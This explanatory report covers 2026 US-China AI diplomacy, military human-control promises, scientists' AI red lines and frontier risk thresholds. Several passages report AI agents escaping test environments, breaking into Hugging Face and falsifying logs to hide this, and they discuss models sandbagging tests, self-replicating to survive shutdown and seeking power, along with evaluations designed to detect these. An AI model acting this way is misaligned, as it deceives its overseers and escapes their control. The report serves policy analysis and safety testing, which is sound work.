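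Russia could have joined the promise on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, which appears in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it did not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders probably could have agreed on a sentence about AI, since the Future of Life Institute reports that all five permanent members have already promised human control, individually or in small groups.

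### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to restart government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the United States in these talks, described a protocol to stop "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from getting powerful models. According to Fudan University, this shifted the discussion from military competition between the two countries to a threat they share.

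Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held the first session of the new dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the Washington summit immediately afterwards, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next session by the end of November. The Chinese foreign ministry said in a readout that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the readout as light on details.

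Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account contains no such statement. In the version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

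| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Possible joint "guardrails"; a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence", next session by November; a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, next session in November; a channel for incidents; a memorandum on military crisis communications |
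| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for AI in major military actions (Bessent, on television) | Closer coordination on AI safety risks; AI always under human control (Xi's appeal to both sides) |

The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible but cover different things. Xi made an appeal about all AI, including, for example, a civilian model that copies itself onto other companies' servers. Bessent reported an agreement that covers only military decisions. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions.

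No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's account may still be accurate, since leaders often agree on more than their officials publish, and China had accepted a similar idea for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But the September summit in Washington gives some reason for caution. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and China went on writing "AI". The two sides may likewise have left Shenzhen with different understandings of the military rule.

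### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. For example, during a tense week over Taiwan, an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing might escape its test environment, break into an American hospital's network and shut it down. American officials would see a cyberattack from China. If Beijing could quickly report that the agent had escaped and which company was running it, Washington might not retaliate.

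Such accidents have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The channel would need considerable preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, serious physical or economic harm. With the lower threshold, staff might receive reports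 every day and stop reading them carefully, while with the higher one, the first report might arrive only after serious harm, such as a hospital closure, had already occurred.

A government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and might reveal how its systems work in doing so. The rival might not believe it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say its agent had escaped. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the officials receiving the call would have to work out which had occurred. Sisson adds that any incident involving nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders.

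The memorandum between the armed forces might help more in a military crisis, because the people answering calls would know what their own ships and aircraft were doing. In the past, China and the United States have had more difficulty getting military hotlines answered than installing them. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) that the usefulness of an AI hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

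### How each government describes the danger

Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI stays under human control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's words reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

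Trump has mostly rejected limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control ...", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Two days later, he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". He had earlier called warnings of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

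His later remarks are milder. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but with some bad elements, and said "we have to watch it". He also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. A president can support guardrails and still refuse to slow down if they limit how people use AI and not how capable it becomes. Bessent takes roughly this position. He has argued for modest, voluntary guardrails at home, and he regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

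Trump explains China's concern differently. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said in September. That may be part of the explanation, since a country that is behind would gain from a pause, and the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks wanted chips. But China may also be worried about losing control of AI. A party journal has little reason to frighten its own readers in order to influence Washington, and Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a founder of Anthropic found similar to his company's.

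Neither government's worry has made it stop competing. The People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. (Later sections deal with proposals to pace AI development itself.)

### Three tests of the Shenzhen wording

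In one interview, Bessent gave three versions of the agreement that would permit quite different uses of AI. In the broadest, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, AI may not be autonomous in major military actions. In the last, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

**A nuclear launch** is clearly a major military action, so only the word "involved" is ambiguous. If the president accepts the response that the software recommends, a human was involved, even if there was little time to question the warning. None of the three versions requires anyone to check the warning against another sensor. They would probably forbid a system that fires by itself once an attack has killed a country's leaders, but a government could argue that a person was involved when an officer switched the system on years earlier. Shenzhen therefore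 adds very little to Lima on nuclear weapons.

Suppose a commander releases 2,000 drones against an island's ports and airfields, and the drones choose their own targets there for the next six hours. This satisfies the last version, because a human launched the operation. The broadest version would require a person to take part in each drone's choice of target. That goes well beyond the expert text that states adopted in September, and the United States has shown no sign of wanting it. The second version could be read either way, because a human decided to attack but the drones chose every target.

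The commander might also avoid the rule by dividing the attack into 100 groups of 20 drones, launched over two days, none of which might count as a "major" operation. Counting drones would be a poor test because one drone that kills a head of government could start a war, while 2,000 that destroy empty runways might not. The governments could define "major" by expected deaths, type of target or risk of escalation, and each definition would cover attacks that the others missed.

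**Automated missile defence.** A warship detects 30 missiles that will reach it in under a minute. The crew cannot approve each interception in time, so an officer puts the system in automatic mode, and it fires at anything that behaves like an incoming missile. Few people would object, since the alternative is to lose the ship. Firing at missiles also does not look like a major military action.

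A mistake by an automatic defence system could have major consequences. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. If a ship in automatic mode shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft near Taiwan, a small defensive action would become a major one, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

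Missile defence also affects how the two governments could define "involved". If switching on the automatic mode counts as involvement, as it must for ships to keep their defences, then launching the swarm surely counts too. Requiring a person to approve each target would forbid the swarm, but also the missile defence. A single rule for all military decisions will therefore probably require no more human involvement than missile defence allows. The governments could avoid this by writing separate rules for defence against missiles and for attacks on people and places. The ICRC already draws a similar line when it proposes to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.

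### What a vague promise between rivals is worth

Leaders have their own reasons to keep a promise like this. Neither president wants a machine to start a war, and the Communist Party, which commands China's army, is unlikely to hand that power to software. A promise that suits both sides needs less inspection than one that goes against their interests. Stating it publicly may still be useful. Each army is tempted to automate because it suspects the other of doing so, and a public commitment from the other side's leader weakens that reason a little. It also gives an officer who opposes an automatic launch system a presidential statement to cite.

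If American officials had insisted on defining "major" before Shenzhen, the two sides might well have agreed on nothing. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

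The opposing argument is that the promise forbids only what neither government was going to do, since no president plans to let software begin a major war. The more likely danger is automation bias lower down the chain of command. Liao told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine's advice unless states clearly define which decisions humans must make. Such dependence would not violate any of Bessent's three versions of the promise, because a human would be involved every time. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

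A promise that neither side can check may also fail in a crisis, when it matters most. If American commanders believed that China had given software control of its drones, they would feel pressure to do the same within hours. They could not inspect the Chinese system, and because "involved" is undefined, China might be able to deny the charge without lying.

The Lima promise of 2024 deserves more weight than the Shenzhen agreement of 2026. Both governments published the Lima promise. It is narrow, but a system that decides to launch nuclear weapons without a person would be a fairly clear breach. It can count as a minimum norm for two of the three largest nuclear powers, though nobody can yet check compliance. The Shenzhen agreement cannot count as a minimum norm until China states it in its own words.

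The two countries could repair the wording by publishing one sentence in both languages, without either showing the other its software. For nuclear weapons, they could adopt the 2022 phrase "informing and executing", which the United States has already accepted, so that the promise covers warnings as well as the final decision. For other forces, they could say which human decisions each of the three cases above requires. Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through some together would be a sensible use of the dialogue, but it would need officers who run missile defences and drone units, and the officials now in charge are a treasury secretary and a vice premier who negotiates trade.

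## Scientists' proposals for AI red lines

Scientists from the United States and China signed a list of things that AI should never do, eight months before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The list was not binding on any government, but it was much broader than the Lima agreement and covered dangers that diplomats had barely discussed, such as AI systems that copy themselves or mislead the people who test them. Campaigners later asked governments to agree on red lines of this kind by the end of 2026. Any such agreement would need a way to detect violations, and finding one has proved harder than naming the dangers.

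### The five Beijing red lines

The list appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing that March. IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. According to IDAIS's published lists, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed in Beijing, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

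The statement lists five red lines but no tests for them, and calls on researchers to develop tests before there is a real risk of a system crossing a line. It is possible to outline what each test would have to do.

Under the rule on replication, no AI system must be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule forbids the ability even if the system never uses it, and it covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. An evaluator could put a model in a sealed network and test whether it can set up a working copy on a second machine, or train a better version of itself, without help.

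Under the rule on power-seeking, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A tester could give an agent a routine job, such as tidying a customer database, leave an administrator's password in one of the files, and see whether the agent uses it to gain access it doesn't need. "Unduly" is hard to apply, because an agent that rents extra servers to finish a report on time has also increased its power. In an essay on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supporters of red lines suggest asking whether an action leaves the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. But renting the servers might meet that description too.

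The statement says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It does not say how large an increase counts as substantial. The obvious test is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Suppose 50 biology students plan the production of a harmless virus using only the internet, and 50 others also use an AI model. If 4 students in the first group and 20 in the second produce a workable plan, the model has raised the success rate from 8% to 40%, which most people would call substantial. A rise from 8% to 12% could easily be chance in groups this small.

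The rule on cyberattacks forbids systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A tester could check for this ability by building a replica of a company's network and seeing whether the model reaches the payment system unaided, but a real attack already provides evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Agents that can do this can probably also cause serious losses, so AI has probably crossed this line already.

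The red line on deception supports the other four. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Testers cannot simply trust a low score, because a model may fail a test on purpose. A better method is for one team to hide a dangerous skill in a model and another to look for it without knowing what it is. If the second team keeps missing the skill, a clean result on the other red lines is only weak evidence that a model complies with them.

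The statement would require developers to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the red lines. Governments would register the most powerful models and training runs. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met a common standard. None of the voluntary declarations on military AI proposes a penalty of this kind.

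### What the later meetings added

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists said developers should show their national authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those in the Beijing statement, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also called for emergency agreements between states and research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on deception because they saw growing evidence that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

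The 2026 meeting in London turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's warning that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The priorities include protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on advanced models. These measures are largely defences against abilities that the Beijing statement was meant to prevent. The change is sensible if those abilities are coming anyway, but it also suggests that the scientists no longer expect the red line on cyberattacks to be respected.

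Chinese officials who met the scientists in 2024 expressed enthusiasm for the red lines, according to IDAIS. Xi has since spoken publicly about losing control of AI. However, DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by losing control as AI safety researchers do. The party may have a broader concern about human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in general. Chinese and Western scientists can therefore sign the same statement even if their governments don't share the same concern.

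### A call for agreement by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned the scientists' idea into a political demand. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

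More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons; Andrew Yao; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. The campaign therefore has support inside the companies it wants to restrict and in both leading AI countries, but no government has signed.

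The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. Some concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Others concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction or replicating without authorisation. One would forbid developing any system that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of it. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, because people worried about surveillance and people worried about superintelligence could both support it, but governments negotiating an agreement would have to choose which red lines to include.

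### Where the lists overlap

In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six domains emerged independently at each one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" may be too strong, since the campaign convened all six. Agreeing on a domain is also much easier than agreeing on a rule. States agreed in Geneva in 2013 that autonomous weapons deserve discussion, but they still dispute what to prohibit.

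One of the six workshops took place at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that met in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed session there with 76 experts from 16 countries. The red lines it lists had notable support in the discussion groups but not full consensus.

| Subject | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples | Six workshop domains | Athens session |
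|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Replication, power-seeking, deception | Replication, systems nobody can switch off | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | No | Only as a target of cyberattacks | No | Yes |
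| Mass surveillance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear launch | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The Athens session proposed much stricter limits on autonomous weapons than those in the text that states adopted in September 2026. One of its red lines would require explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement, so a person would have to confirm each strike by the drone searching the valley for tanks. Some participants wanted to pursue the rule through the existing UN talks, while others feared that the talks would weaken it.

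Participants in the session also discussed how to make red lines measurable. For manipulation, they proposed uplift studies comparing people alone, people with AI help, and AI alone. There was strong consensus for requiring independent experts to test models before release. Participants also wanted developers to keep tamper-proof records of their systems' abilities and limits, so that nobody could alter the claims later. Self-improvement was harder to measure because AI already helps to build its successors in a continuous process, so any cut-off would look arbitrary. Many participants warned that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic, but some feared that waiting for quantifiable evidence of psychological harm might mean never acting.

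### Where the demand stands in December 2026

With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The campaign had proposed working towards it at the year's main meetings, but little has happened as planned.

The campaign hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February. Safety was on the programme, at least in side events such as one described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But when the campaign later reviewed its progress, it mentioned only a workshop in Delhi during the summit and no endorsement by states. It also hoped that countries in the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, would take up the idea. The texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention that process, according to Brookings' *A summer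 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The campaign also wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI to publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July identified risks including cyberattacks and a superintelligence that people might struggle to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The article's summary mentions no red lines. In September the panel described the Hugging Face break-in in a brief on misaligned agents. That brief could serve as evidence for a red line, but governments would still have to decide what to forbid.

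The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to define red lines as the campaign had wanted. It attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, and will meet again in New York in 2027 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments not to wait for all 193 member states before protecting children.

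In September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

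On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres had asked countries for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. His deadline would fall almost a year after the campaign's, and such a framework would not have to prohibit anything. The last 2026 event on The Future Society's calendar of opportunities is the G20 summit, which the United States will host on 14 and 15 December.

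The Athens participants had largely expected this. Two months after the campaign began, they broadly agreed that the most practical approach was to proceed gradually through government purchasing rules, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. For weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to extend existing treaties to AI through court rulings rather than negotiate new and possibly weaker ones.

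### What national laws forbid

If countries already had similar prohibitions at home, negotiators could build a treaty from them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such common ground outside the United States and China. Their sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded each relevant provision separately, and noted when a completed search found no rule. They did not cover defence or national security.

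Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of those on capabilities. Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. Although most of the prohibitions concern uses, the international debate is largely about what AI systems should be able to do.

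A government can test for a capability before a company releases a model, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. Still, it is understandable that these countries prefer bans on use, because they cannot inspect a model while a company in California or Hangzhou is training it.

Prohibitions are least common for the AI risks that could do the most harm. Among 127 prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues found one on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. On loss of control, the Emirati texts forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously, New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and kill switches, India wants human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed in some cases. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies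 a capability level at which it takes effect, and 56% do not say who would notice a breach. Absolute bans are especially weak on detection, since 27 of the 39 name no means of detecting a breach.

Some of the binding law that does exist falls outside the campaign's six domains, such as the EU's bans on scraping facial images and on some kinds of biometric identification. The study is a working paper, and one of its authors works for The Future Society, which helps run the campaign. If anything, that connection makes the main result more credible, because the campaign would have benefited from finding more common ground.

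### Turning "no self-replication" into a test

In their essay, the supporters consider self-replication easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. Self-replication is therefore a fair test of what a precise rule can achieve.

The rule "No AI may copy itself" needs conditions, because a model is a set of files, and files are easy to copy. An agent that runs a company's nightly backup might copy its own files along with everything else, and nobody wants to forbid that. A regulator might write that a model fails if, without help from any person, it gets a working copy of itself running for an hour on a machine that its developer does not control. This would allow the backup, which is not a working copy, and would also allow an agent to start 50 more copies on its developer's servers to handle a busy morning.

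Evaluators could give the model access to its own files, a server that appears to belong to another company, and $200, and tell it to survive a shutdown planned for noon. If it fails in all 100 attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result is, by a common statistical rule of thumb, about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. Even at 1 in 100,000, a million attempts a day would produce about ten copies a day. This tests only what the model can do when told to. To learn whether it would try on its own, evaluators would have to give it some other job and let it discover the planned shutdown.

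The conditions that exclude harmless cases also exclude dangerous ones. A model that pays a contractor to copy its files passes because a person helped it. A model that trains a slightly different successor with the same aims also passes, unless the regulator defines "itself" more broadly. So does a copy hidden among the developer's own servers, though it might have more computing power there than anywhere else. A developer could also train a model to behave well whenever it sees a planned shutdown and an unfamiliar server, which would improve its score but change little about its behavior in other situations.

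The rule can also cover the wrong programs and miss dangerous ones. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread copies of itself across the early internet without any intelligence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their developer's control without needing to copy themselves. The danger is that people can no longer find and stop what an AI system is doing, and copying is only one way that could happen.

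The more recent *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which followed a meeting of Nobel laureates in July, addresses the danger more directly. It would forbid organisations and governments from pursuing fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A regulator could test whether a company has these means with a drill in which one team hides running copies of a model across the company's network and the staff must find and stop all of them within an hour. A company that passed could still lose control of a smarter system, but failing would be a serious warning.

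The supporters' essay proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For replication, the nightly backup would be acceptable, a secret copy on a stranger's server would be unacceptable, and an agent that starts extra copies under a general instruction to "keep the service running" would be in the grey area. This approach would work best if the law kept a broad prohibition and treated each test as evidence, so that failing a test would establish a breach but passing it would not prove compliance.

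### Why researchers disagree about red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes held in August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, most of them AI researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response.

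The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the split in their views, because those who agreed to talk may not be typical and the interviewers defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response" when someone crosses it. The questions also concerned automated AI research, where lines are especially hard to draw, so a researcher who doubts a red line there might still want one on biological weapons.

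The replication test illustrates one objection to concrete red lines. A forecaster at a non-profit said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A vague rule avoids this problem but leaves each company to decide what it means. Supporters of vague rules can point out that humanitarian law has long used vague standards, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm. But armies have argued about that word over many wars, and clarifying "loss of control" in the same way would require repeated incidents of the kind the red line is meant to prevent.

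Researchers also disagree about when governments should draw red lines. Acting too early may forbid something useful. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, but far more capable models are now in everyday use. The campaign replies that waiting leaves less room to act, and a line drawn too late is useless. The UN's scientific panel has warned that evidence may arrive only after it is too late, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). The case for waiting has also weakened since the interviews. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

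A researcher at a leading company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others feared enforcement would require intrusive surveillance. Companies and governments would also have strong incentives to game the tests. Independent testing would help, because companies would no longer assess the models they want to sell, but it would not settle every dispute between rivals. The Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting, who supports shared verification, warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that politics will still affect where the lines go and whose test data the testers use.

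The proponents' case also contains a conflict. The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", yet its supporters admit in their essay that developers probably cannot prove that many of today's language models will stay within them. Demanding that proof might force regulators to withdraw most of the models now in use, and few governments would regard that as a minimum. The supporters reply that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, and that nuclear regulators also demand proof before anyone knows how to provide it. This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof. But a country that withdrew its AI models alone might fall behind a rival, which is not usually a risk when a country refuses to license a power station.

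Almost all the researchers supported more transparency, and some preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested that companies report how far they have automated their own research and which models they use only internally. Governments would find such rules easier to accept, and the reports would help them decide where to set a red line. But if a report showed that a model had begun to improve itself faster than its developers could follow, officials would still have to decide whether to halt it, and without an agreed limit they would have to negotiate one during the emergency.

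## Numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments promised to decide in advance how much risk from AI is too much. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it had chosen them. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below the threshold. Companies could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or some other factor, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed it.

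The next day 27 governments and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The severe risks they named were that AI could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and that it could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025. The United States, India and Israel signed this statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although Zhipu AI had signed the companies' version.

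### What the signatories delivered

Governments delivered very little. At the French summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, aviation and the nuclear industry. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a useful discussion but no shared threshold. It ends with open questions, such as how to measure a threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. The 27 governments have apparently not agreed on a threshold since.

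METR, which evaluates AI models, lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, it compared 12 such frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot commit to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest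 protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

This is a good argument for a shared minimum, and also a retreat from the Seoul promise, which did not depend on what competitors did. (The Seoul text did allow companies to change their approach if they explained why.)

Companies can also change their own thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, many models already gave "significant help". Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold the following month. A model now crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. The new wording is more precise and probably closer to the danger the company had in mind. But Anthropic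 made the change when its own models had arguably already crossed the old threshold, and it didn't need anyone else's permission.

OpenAI's thresholds have affected its decisions about training and release. In August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the higher of its two levels for cyberattacks. Partly for that reason, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not forbid release. By November the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

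However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to a different unreleased model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the model behind the break-in had no such rating. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework to cover training as well as release.

### Risk, capability and computing power

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Risk is the quantity people care about, but they cannot measure it directly in an AI model and have to estimate it from assumptions about attackers, victims and defences.

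A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as taking over a simulated company network without help. A test before release can measure this, but the result does not show whether anyone will use the ability or how much damage they would do.

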